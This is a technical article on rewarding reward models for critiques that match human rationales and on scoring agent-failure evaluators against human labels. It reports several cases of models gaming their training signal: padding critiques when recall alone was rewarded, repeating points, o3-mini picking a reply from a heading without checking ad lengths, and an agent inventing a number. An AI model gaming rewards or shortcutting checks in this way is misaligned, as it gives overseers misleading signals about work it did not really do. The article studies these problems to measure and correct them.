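RM-NLHF, a method from Wang, Wang and colleagues, gives the reward model a bonus when its critique makes the same core points as the human critique. A core point is a reason strong enough to decide the comparison by itself. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini lists the core points in both critiques and counts the matches. Two points match only if they make the same claim about the same reply.

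If the human critique has h points, the model's critique has g and m of them match, precision is m/g and recall is m/h. F1 combines the two and is the same formula as the overlap between two annotators' rationales:

F1 = 2m / (h + g).

The reward then depends on the format, the verdict and this score:

| Output | Reward |
|---|---|
| Invalid format | −1 |
| Wrong verdict | 0 |
| Right verdict, F1 of 0.5 or less | 1 |
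| Right verdict, F1 above 0.5 | 1 + λ |

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. A wrong verdict earns no bonus because it almost always comes with a flawed critique.

In the airline run, suppose the human rationale contains three points: the ticket was basic economy, the policy rules out changes to that fare, and the 24-hour rule covers only cancellation. The model's critique includes the first two and adds that the agent should have apologized and mentioned the price. Two of its four points match, so F1 is 4/7, or about 0.57, and the critique gets the bonus. If only one point matched, F1 would be 2/7, or about 0.29, and the critique would not get the bonus even though the verdict was right.

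The first critique earns the bonus even though it misses the cause, so a team that wants its reward model to diagnose agent errors should also require critiques to match on the cause.

The bonus is especially useful when all the verdicts are right. The training method samples eight critiques per example and reinforces those whose reward is above the group's average. If the reward depends only on the verdict and all eight verdicts are right, every critique gets the same reward and the model learns nothing from the example. With the bonus, critiques that include the human's points can get a higher reward than the others.

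Rewarding recall alone would encourage padding. A model could list twelve points, cover all three points in the human critique and get perfect recall, but its F1 would be only 6/15, or 0.4. When the team rewarded recall alone, the model learned to write far too many points, and its benchmark results got worse as its training reward rose. With F1 as the reward, the model still began to repeat identical points late in training, so the team instructed GPT-5 mini to give any critique that repeats itself a score of 0.

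If the human critique identifies a fatal error, such as a harmful statement or a critical factual mistake, that error counts as the only human point. The model's critique must then identify the same error and include at most one other core point, because F1 is 2/3 with two points but 0.5 with three. A similar rule would suit agent records with a single root cause.

The team tested the measure on 49 examples in which people had judged the model's critique to be correct or incorrect. GPT-5 mini's verdicts matched these judgements in only 24 cases without the human critique, but in 42 with F1 on core points. This suggests that a human critique can make a weak judge fairly good. The sample is small, however, and the 95% interval for 42 out of 49 is about 73% to 93%. Comparing all points instead of core points gave 38 matches, so the evidence for using only core points is a difference of four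 examples.

### Predicting the reward without a human critique

Of the 164,062 pairs in the team's training data, only 36,255 have a human critique. For the others, an auxiliary model named MetaRM predicts the reward. It takes the request, both replies and the generated critique as input and outputs a number between 0 and 1 + λ. It learns from the pairs with human critiques, using the values in the reward table as targets.

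On the remaining pairs, the reward still depends first on the verdict, and it is 0 if the verdict is wrong. If the verdict is right, the reward is the prediction or 1, whichever is larger, so a prediction of 1.3 gives a reward of 1.3 and a prediction of 0.8 gives a reward of 1.

The critiques change as the reward model learns, so the team updates MetaRM at every training step. A version trained only once became steadily less accurate.

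In one experiment, the team used human critiques for only half of HelpSteer3. With MetaRM covering the other half, the reward model did about as well as with human critiques for all the data. With no bonus on the other half, it did worse than with no bonus at all. The team suspects that the two kinds of reward conflicted.

Results from Li, Wang and colleagues support the same conclusion. When they rewarded critiques on only the 12,000 examples with human critiques and used verdicts alone for the other 48,000, Google's Gemma 3 12B averaged 67.4, the same as when they rewarded verdicts alone on all 60,000. Extending the critique reward to the whole set raised the average to 70.3. A team with few human critiques may therefore do better to extend the critique reward to all its examples than to limit it to those with human critiques.

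### Benchmark results and a rerun

To measure the effect of the critique reward, Wang, Wang and colleagues trained a second 7-billion-parameter model on the same data without it. The model with the reward did better on all seven benchmarks. The paper reports an average accuracy of 64.8% with the reward and 61.6% without it, a gain of 3.2 points. But the seven results listed for the model with the reward average 63.4%, which makes the gain about 1.9 points.

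The following table compares the team's models with others on the same benchmarks, using the corrected average for the smaller one.

| Model | Type | Parameters | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1 | Generative | 7 billion | 57.6% |
| RRM | Generative | 7 billion | 58.9% |
| RM-NLHF | Generative | 7 billion | 63.4% |
| Skywork-Reward | Scalar | 8 billion | 68.7% |
| RM-R1 | Generative | 32 billion | 70.4% |
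| RRM | Generative | 32 billion | 70.1% |
| RM-NLHF | Generative | 32 billion | 73.0% |
| GPT-5 | Prompted as a judge | Not public | 74.6% |

RM-R1 and RRM started from the same base models as RM-NLHF but used different training data, so the critique reward may explain only part of the gap. The small scalar model beat all three small generative ones, though it has a different base model. A team that needs only a score from a small model should still try a scalar one first.

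The team also trained a chat model with each of its two small reward models. On average, four judge models rated the replies from RM-NLHF training better in 52.3% of cases and the others better in 39.4%. The lead was 23 points with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, but between 5 and 6 points with two of the other judges.

When Li, Wang and colleagues reran RM-NLHF, they found almost no benefit. Its average score was 66.3 with one base model, compared with 65.9 for rewarding verdicts alone, and 67.2 with the other, compared with 67.4. They were promoting a competing method and had less reason to tune this one. They also used different base models from the original study, used about a third as many training pairs, and trained only a small set of added weights. The rerun suggests that the gain depends on the details of the setup, but it doesn't refute the original result.

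### Other ways to score the reasons

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, found that rewarding a model only for its verdicts can make its reasons worse. Their base model gave about 25% of the reasons that people had listed, and 21% after training on verdicts alone. Reasons that praised one reply without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62% of the total. The model could choose the right reply without checking the evidence, so training did little to encourage checking.

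OpenAI's o3-mini took such a shortcut when comparing two replies to a user who had asked for ads of at most 100 characters. It chose the right reply, but only because the heading included the words "Under 100 Characters". It never checked the length of the ads, although one of the reasons humans gave for their choice was that the other reply exceeded the limit.

The team multiplies the reward for the verdict by a reward for the reasons, so a right verdict with no matching reasons earns nothing. The model lists its reasons in order of importance, and each can match only one human reason. For each match, the team calculates the share of reasons up to that position that match. The reward for the reasons is the sum of these shares divided by the number of human reasons. With the combined reward, the model gave 37% of the human reasons. Compared with training on verdicts alone, the average score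 over two benchmarks rose from 76.8 to 82.9 for one model and from 80.3 to 84.6 for a larger one.

Li, Wang and colleagues turn each human critique into a checklist and train a model to write similar checklists for pairs without a human critique. Another model marks each item as matched, missing or incorrect in the generated critique. The bonus is λ times 2m / (2m + u + 2e), where m, u and e are the numbers of matched, missing and incorrect items. With this method, the average scores of their two models rose from 65.9 to 69.2 and from 67.4 to 70.3. The gains grew as they increased the number of human critiques from 3,000 to 12,000.

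The three formulas treat padding differently. Suppose a critique reaches the right verdict and makes four points, and the first and third match two of the three human points. The table shows its reward before and after the model adds four irrelevant points at the end.

| Method | Four points | Eight points |
|---|---|---|
| RM-NLHF | 1 + λ | 1 |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Li, Wang and colleagues | 1 + 0.8λ | 1 + 0.8λ |

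Only RM-NLHF penalizes padding. Li, Wang and colleagues report that their critiques were about as long as those from other methods, so padding was probably not a problem in their experiments. A team that trains for longer should monitor the length of its critiques.

Multiplying the rewards helps with pairs built from corrections, where a generative model can also learn to recognize human phrasing and guess the verdict without reading the policy. RM-NLHF gives such a guess a reward of 1 even if the critique is worthless, but with multiplication the reward is 0 unless the critique also gives a human reason.

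### Critics for agents

Critics for agents often judge one action at a time, before the agent carries it out. *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (Lee, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces one named HIVIG. If HIVIG rejects an action, it names the type of error and explains the problem, and the agent then revises the action. A model that outputs only a score can only choose among the actions the agent has already proposed, which doesn't help when all of them are bad.

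The team created its training data by reversing the usual order of annotation:

1. Take a correct action from a successful run.
2. Have a model, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, change it into a plausible mistake of one of 12 types, such as clicking next to a button.
3. Mark the position of the click on the screenshot with a red X.
4. Have the same model explain why the correct or altered action is right or wrong.

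The team hid the agent's description of what it meant to do in 30% of the examples, so the critic would have to look at the screen. An automatic filter removed poor examples, and people agreed with its decisions 76.6% of the time. The team trained a critic with 8 billion parameters on the resulting 32,000 error analyses and 20,000 examples of how to summarize a run so far.

The critic raised average success on web, phone and desktop tasks from 31.0% to 38.3% for one agent and from 41.4% to 50.4% for another. With critiques from a larger model that was only prompted to write them, the agents reached 32.5% and 41.2%. HIVIG also gives the agent a summary of earlier progress, so the critiques account for only part of the improvement.

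This method produces a correct action for every error without human annotators. But the errors are invented and, like the mistakes people make in demonstrations, may differ from those that agents make. Records of real agent failures avoid this problem.

A critic can also help by filtering training data. *Scalable Data Synthesis for Computer Use Agents with Step-Level Filtering* (He, Chawla and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's o4-mini to score each step of successful web runs from 0 to 10. The model considered three alternative actions and lowered the score if one was clearly better. Fewer than half of the steps passed the filter. An agent trained on only those steps completed 39.6% of its test tasks, compared with 29.9% for an agent trained on all the steps. The team then trained a smaller reward model to reproduce o4-mini's scores at lower cost.

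*Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026) combines both kinds of output in a model that writes its reasoning, a critique and a score. The agent can use the critique to revise its answer, and developers can use the score in reinforcement learning.

Another option is to train a critic model by rewarding critiques that lead to successful revisions. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried this on reasoning problems in *Critique-RL* and found that the critic's advice improved but its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones did not. Depending on the exact reward, the critic either left too many wrong answers alone or caused the model revising the answers to change right ones. Training worked better when the team first rewarded the critic for judging answers correctly, then added the reward for successful revisions. For agents, the revision reward would require rerunning the task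 after each critique, which is much slower than having a model revise a short answer.

Lee and colleagues and He and colleagues both trained their critics on model-generated text or scores. A published reward model for agents that was trained on human-written rationales is hard to find, although one may exist. Whether human rationales would produce a better critic than model-written ones is therefore an open question.

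One obstacle is the shortage of data. Li, Wang and colleagues' smallest set of human critiques had 3,000 examples, while TRAIL describes 841 errors. A model with privileged information, like the CAFT expert, could write most of the critiques. The team could then use a few hundred human rationales to check these critiques and to score the reward model's own critiques during training.

The training data also needs steps that people have reviewed and found correct. Corrections exist only for errors, so a critic trained on corrections alone can learn to reject every action. In the airline case, the team could include runs in which the agent rightly changes a flexible ticket, with a short note on why the policy allows it.

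## Scoring automatic evaluators against human rationales

With a few hundred human rationales, researchers can measure how often an evaluator finds an error for the right reason, but they can't train a good critic on those rationales alone.

### What a label score hides

Suppose an evaluator diagnoses 10 failed runs. In each run, a person has already labeled the root-cause step and explained the error.

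| | Right reason | Wrong reason | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right step | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Wrong step | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The evaluator finds the right step in 6 of 10 runs, so its label score is 60%. But in two of those six runs, its reason is wrong. In the airline run, for example, it might attribute the error at step 3 to a missing lookup. A developer who trusted this diagnosis would remind the agent to look up bookings, and the agent would keep promising changes that the policy forbids. If both the step and the reason must be right, the score falls to 40%.

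Stricter scoring can also reverse a ranking. If a second evaluator finds only five of the ten steps but gives the right reason for each, it scores lower than the first on labels (50% against 60%) and higher on complete diagnoses (50% against 40%).

An evaluator can give the right reason for an error but the wrong step. It might explain that the agent confused cancelling with changing, but place the error at step 4, where the agent called the change tool. A label score counts this as a miss, although a developer could act on the explanation. Real evaluators do this. When Wang, Xie and Huo tested models on failed coding runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave slightly more matching explanations than matching steps.

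### How each measure can mislead

| Measure | What counts as correct | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Exact step | The evaluator names the labeled step | A lucky guess counts, and a neighboring step doesn't |
| Step within two | Its step is at most two away from the label | In a short run, almost any answer passes |
| Category | It names the labeled category | Always naming the most common category can score well |
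| Category and step | Both match | The reason can still be false |
| Similar explanations | A model judges that both texts give the same cause | The model may be too lenient or may prefer a certain style |
| Same action | The proposed action is identical to the human correction | Other good actions count as wrong |
| Equivalent action | The proposed action meets the annotator's condition | A vague condition accepts poor actions |
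| Successful action | The agent completes the task after taking the action | The agent may succeed by luck or by breaking a rule |

In the five-step airline run, an evaluator that always answers "step 3" is within two steps of any possible label. A two-step tolerance makes more sense for the desktop runs in CUAErrorBench, which can have 50 steps. But a step two away from the label may contain a different mistake, which only the explanation would show.

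Always choosing the most common category scores well when that category dominates. In 76 of the 144 CUAErrorBench runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, people attributed the failure to task reasoning and control, so a program that always gave this answer would score 52.8%. The three models that Zhang and colleagues asked for a single-pass diagnosis scored between 44.4% and 50.7%. On the 30 runs by Qwen 3.5, the constant answer would score 63.3%, more than any of the three models scored with either of the two methods. Reports of category accuracy should therefore include the score of the constant answer.

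Counting a diagnosis as correct only when both the category and the step match removes most chance matches. But a diagnosis that is one step off then scores the same as one that is completely wrong, and the score still doesn't reflect the reason given for the diagnosis.

How to score a proposed correction depends on the type of action. Exact match may be fair if the agent chooses from a few buttons. In the airline run, it would give every evaluator a zero, because none will write the annotator's message word for word. It is better to check whether the proposed message meets the annotator's condition for an acceptable reply. Executing the correction is the most direct test, but if the test only compares the final database with the goal, it would also accept an agent that cancelled and rebooked without asking the customer.

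An evaluator's diagnoses can be useful even when its label score is low. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the human step and subtype in only 28 of the 144 runs. Reruns guided by its diagnoses still completed almost as many tasks as reruns guided by human ones, though the two sets of reruns also differed in other ways.

### Results on CUAErrorBench

Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of diagnosing a failed desktop run. In the first, a model received the text of the whole run with screenshots of the last few steps and answered in one pass. In the second, their debugger let the model open individual steps and compare the screen before and after each action before submitting its diagnosis. The table shows how often each method matched the human labels on both the subtype and the exact step, with the single pass listed first.

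| Model that made the diagnosis | 144 runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 runs by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 runs by Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.1% → 19.4% | 10.0% → 10.0% | 10.0% → 16.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 7.6% → 14.6% | 6.7% → 3.3% | 3.3% → 13.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% → 15.3% | 10.0% → 16.7% | 10.0% → 10.0% |

On the large group of 144 runs, all three models gained between 7 and 10 percentage points. A gain of this size could just about be luck for one model, but that is less likely for three, even though they diagnosed the same runs. On the small groups, three of the six scores rose, two stayed the same and one fell. Each run in a small group accounts for 3.3 points, so the changes range from one run fewer to three runs more.

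The comparison doesn't show whether the debugger did better because it had access to more screenshots, because it could choose which steps to inspect, or both. With a single pass, the model had no screenshot of the root-cause step unless the error came near the end.

Even the best score by an automatic evaluator is far below human agreement. Two annotators agreed on both step and subtype in at least 72% of all runs in the dataset, although both could see a machine's proposal.

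CUAErrorBench contains human evidence and corrections for every run, but these scores are based only on the categories and steps. They therefore don't show how many of the 28 matching diagnoses also gave the right reason.

### Results on AgentHallu

Liu and colleagues gave 13 models the complete record of a run and asked whether the final answer was wrong, which step was responsible and why. GPT-5 then rated each explanation against the human-approved one on a scale from 1 to 5.

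Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, identifying the step with the error in 41.1% of the wrong runs and averaging 2.4 for its explanations. A random guess would find the step in 8.7% of cases. Human annotators initially agreed on the step in 77.9% of cases, so ambiguous runs explain only some of Gemini's misses. The test also helps some models and hurts others in ways that are hard to measure. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the worked solutions that helped annotators find the errors, but runs were also removed from the dataset when four models, including these two, gave a unanimous verdict.

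A model could recognize that an answer was wrong without finding the cause. GPT-5 correctly judged whether the answer was right in 70.6% of runs, the most of any model, while calling every run wrong would have been correct in 63.9%. It found the responsible step in only 32.7% of the runs with wrong answers.

Errors in tool use were the hardest to locate. The five commercial models located 11.6% of them on average, and Gemini 2.5 Pro located 14.6%. GPT-5 did worse on longer runs, locating the error in 40.3% of runs with at most five steps and 23.9% of those with 11 or more, although longer runs also have more steps to choose from.

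The model located errors better when it was shown the run one step at a time. After each step it judged whether an error had occurred, and it stopped at the first one it found. GPT-5 located 42.7% of the errors this way, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro had in a single pass, but it processed more than three times as many tokens and became slightly worse at judging whether a run contained any error.

The explanation scores are harder to interpret. Some averages are below 1, such as GPT-5's 0.6 for tool-use errors, which is impossible if every explanation received at least 1 point. Some cases must have counted as 0, probably those in which the model detected no error and so gave no explanation. An average of 2.4 could then mean mediocre explanations throughout, or scores of 4 on 60% of the runs and 0 on the rest. Evaluators should get two scores, one for how many errors they detect and one for how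 well they explain them.

### Results on TRAIL

TRAIL is a different kind of test because each run can contain several errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model Deshpande and colleagues tested in 2025, had a joint score of only 11% for error location and category across the web-research and bug-fixing runs. Three of their eight models couldn't process the bug-fixing runs because the records were too long.

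The models also gave each run an overall quality score, which is a poor substitute for finding errors. On the web-research runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores correlated with human scores at 0.74, the highest of all the models, but its joint score was 0.047.

Two companies later tested their own evaluation systems on TRAIL. *AgentCompass* (Kartik, Sapra and colleagues, 2025) describes FutureAGI's system, which first plans which parts of a run to examine and then analyzes them. Madvil and colleagues published results for Deepchecks' system in May 2026. That system uses GPT-5.4 to check each span separately against general criteria, such as whether the reasoning is sound, and also checks the agent's behavior over the whole run.

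| Evaluator | Source | Localization: web research, bug fixing | Joint: web research, bug fixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole run at once | Deshpande and colleagues | 0.546, 0.238 | 0.183, 0.050 |
| AgentCompass | Kartik and colleagues | 0.657, 0.250 | 0.239, 0.051 |
| GPT-5.4, whole run at once | Madvil and colleagues | 0.292, 0.070 | 0.146, 0.014 |
| Deepchecks' system with GPT-5.4 | Madvil and colleagues | 0.823, 0.860 | 0.616, 0.638 |

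The scores for Deepchecks' system are much higher than the others, but they don't mean that it found more than 60% of the errors. Madvil and colleagues define localization accuracy as

correctly flagged spans / all flagged spans.

This formula doesn't count missed errors, and neither does the joint score, which is also a share of the predicted errors. Suppose six spans of a run contain errors. An evaluator that correctly flags one span and no others scores 100%, although it missed five errors. An evaluator that flags eight spans and finds five of the six errors scores 62.5%. A fair report would also give the share of annotated errors that the evaluator found, which is 17% for the first evaluator and 83% for the second.

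Deepchecks' system also had the highest category scores in the comparison. Those scores do fall when an evaluator misses errors, so the system probably didn't get its other scores by flagging very little.

The system scored much higher than GPT-5.4 on its own, though both use the same model. Madvil and colleagues conclude that the evaluation method limits evaluators, rather than the model's ability. The result for step-by-step reading on AgentHallu is consistent with this. But 575 of TRAIL's 1,987 spans contain an error, so flagging spans at random should score about 0.29. If errors are about equally common in TRAIL's web research and bug-fixing parts, GPT-5.4 on its own did no better than chance on web research and far worse than chance on bug fixing.

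A score so far below chance suggests a problem other than poor judgement. TRAIL identifies each span by a 16-character code. A model that reads the whole run has to copy that code correctly, while a system that checks one span at a time already has it. Numbering the spans 1, 2, 3 and testing GPT-5.4 again would show how much of the gap comes from copying mistakes.

Deepchecks' system doesn't use TRAIL's categories, so a second model assigns one to each flagged span based on the failed criteria, the scores and the written rationale. The joint score therefore depends on this model as well as the evaluator. A team could test the second model by giving it TRAIL's human-written descriptions without their category labels and counting how often it picks the annotator's category.

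The translation also converts rationales back into labels. TRAIL includes a human description of every error, and Deepchecks' system writes a reason for every verdict, but none of the scores measures how well the reasons match the descriptions.

### When the answer key is incomplete

If an evaluator reports a real error that the annotators missed, the report counts as a false alarm, so a thorough evaluator can score lower than a superficial one.

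Kartik and colleagues argue that this happened to AgentCompass. They reviewed its false positives on TRAIL by hand and write that a "significant portion" were valid errors. They give no count but describe five runs. FutureAGI has a commercial interest in this conclusion, because it turns AgentCompass's apparent mistakes into evidence of the system's quality.

The examples vary in strength. In one run, a sub-agent reported that it couldn't find a number, and the main agent made one up. According to the paper, the annotators had marked only the poor search, though the invented answer is clearly a separate error. However, Madvil and colleagues describe a very similar TRAIL run in which the annotators marked both errors. If it is the same run, nothing was missing from the answer key.

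In another example, an agent printed 1,000 characters of a file although its instructions allowed only 500. The annotators recorded this as a failure to follow instructions, while AgentCompass labeled it a security risk, so they disagreed about both category and severity. The security reading is also weak, because Deshpande and colleagues say they put output limits into the bug-fixing agent's instructions to provoke mistakes and do not mention protecting data.

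Kartik and colleagues also call the system's moderate correlation with human quality scores (0.43 and 0.41) "expected and even desirable", because the system finds errors that people overlooked. One could use this argument to excuse almost any disagreement with people, so it needs support from reviewers who have no stake in the result.

Rationales make such a review possible. Suppose an evaluator reports three errors in the airline run that don't match the human label:

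| Evaluator's label | Evaluator's reason | What the reviewer checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy violation, step 1 | The agent didn't verify the customer's identity. | Does the policy require this? | If so, the annotator missed an error |
| Policy violation, step 4 | The agent changed a basic economy flight. | Does the human rationale already cover this? | A consequence of the error at step 3 |
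| Misread observation, step 2 | The agent overlooked the fare. | What did the agent write at step 3? | False, because it mentions the fare |

A reviewer with only the first column would have to reread the run to judge each claim. She can use the evaluator's reason to decide where to look, and the human rationale to check whether the annotator has already recorded the same mistake.

The reviewer should not know whether a claim comes from an annotator or an evaluator. The team can mix in some errors from the answer key and some invented ones to see whether she accepts too many claims or too few. If she rejects many of the errors the annotators recorded, the key has false entries as well as gaps.

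Reviewers can adjust the score by checking only a sample of the unmatched reports. Suppose an evaluator reports 100 errors, and 60 match the key. A reviewer checks 20 of the other 40, chosen at random, and accepts 5. About 10 of the 40 are then probably real, which raises the estimated share of correct reports from 60% to about 70%. The 95% interval is wide, from about 64% to 79%, because the sample is small.

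When comparing several evaluators, the team should review unmatched reports from all of them and add every confirmed error to the key. Reviewing only one evaluator's reports would give that evaluator credit for errors that the others may also have found.

### Validating the model that compares explanations

People can compare a few dozen pairs of explanations, but a benchmark with hundreds of runs and many evaluators usually needs a model to make the comparisons. People should score a sample of the same pairs before anyone relies on the model's scores.

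Liu and colleagues compared four automatic measures with human ratings of 100 explanations from five models, spread evenly over five types of error. Three annotators rated each explanation on a five-point scale. The table shows how closely each measure followed the human ranking, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Measure | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.32 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.44 |
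| Rating by Qwen3-32B | 0.78 |
| Rating by GPT-5 | 0.86 |

This is good evidence for using a capable model instead of text similarity. The team also checked whether GPT-5 favored its own explanations. Its average rating of them was within 0.15 points of the human average, about the same gap as for other models' explanations. It rated Gemini 2.5 Pro's explanations lower than people did.

Scores can be wrong even when their rank correlation with human scores is high. If GPT-5 gave every explanation one point more than people did, the correlation would be perfect, but a pass mark of 4 would admit every explanation that people had rated 3. The sample also included explanations from both weak and strong models. Telling a poor explanation from a good one is easier than ranking several good ones, so the correlation may be lower among the explanations of a single strong evaluator.

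Validating an evaluator's labels doesn't validate its explanations. In *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 assign failed database runs to failure types that people had defined. One of the researchers checked 30 runs and agreed fully with the model in 20, partly in 3 and not at all in 7. The 95% interval for the rate of full agreement is about 49% to 81%.

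The team then had GPT-5.4 label the same failures. The kappa between the two models was 0.80 for runs that failed before the agent made a plan, but 0.42 to 0.46 for wrong plans, wrong data and faulty implementation. Both models ranked the failure types in the same order by frequency, but GPT-5 attributed 57% of wrong answers to faulty implementation and GPT-5.4 attributed 44%. Such labels may be good enough for deciding which type of failure to study first, but they are less suitable for diagnosing a particular run. Agreement between two models can't replace a human check.

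To validate a model that compares explanations, a team could proceed as follows:

1. Collect about 200 pairs of human and evaluator explanations, including pairs with the same label but different causes.
2. Have two people decide independently whether each pair gives the same cause, without seeing the model's verdict or the evaluator's name.
3. Settle their disagreements, and record how often they occurred.
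4. Calculate how often the model accepts pairs that people accepted, and how often it accepts pairs that people rejected.

The two rates in the last item matter more than overall agreement because they allow the team to correct the evaluator's score. If the model accepts a share s of true matches and a share f of false ones, and it accepts a share q of all the evaluator's explanations, the true share of matching explanations is approximately

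(q − f) / (s − f).

Suppose the model accepts 95% of true matches and 20% of false ones, and it accepts an evaluator's reason as right in 50% of runs. The corrected figure is (0.50 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 40%. The correction depends on accurate estimates of the two acceptance rates. If the model wrongly accepts 10 of 100 false matches, the 95% interval for that rate is about 6% to 17%.

The team can also alter human rationales to find specific weaknesses in the model that compares them. In the airline rationale, it could change only "misapplied the 24-hour rule" to "overlooked the fare". If the model still accepts the pair, it is comparing the topic rather than the cause. The team can also add a few true but irrelevant sentences to test whether length improves the score, or reword the rationale to test whether the model recognizes the same cause.

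When the model rejects an evaluator's explanation, a person should check a sample of these cases against the run. The human rationale may be wrong, or the run may have a second cause that the annotator didn't record.
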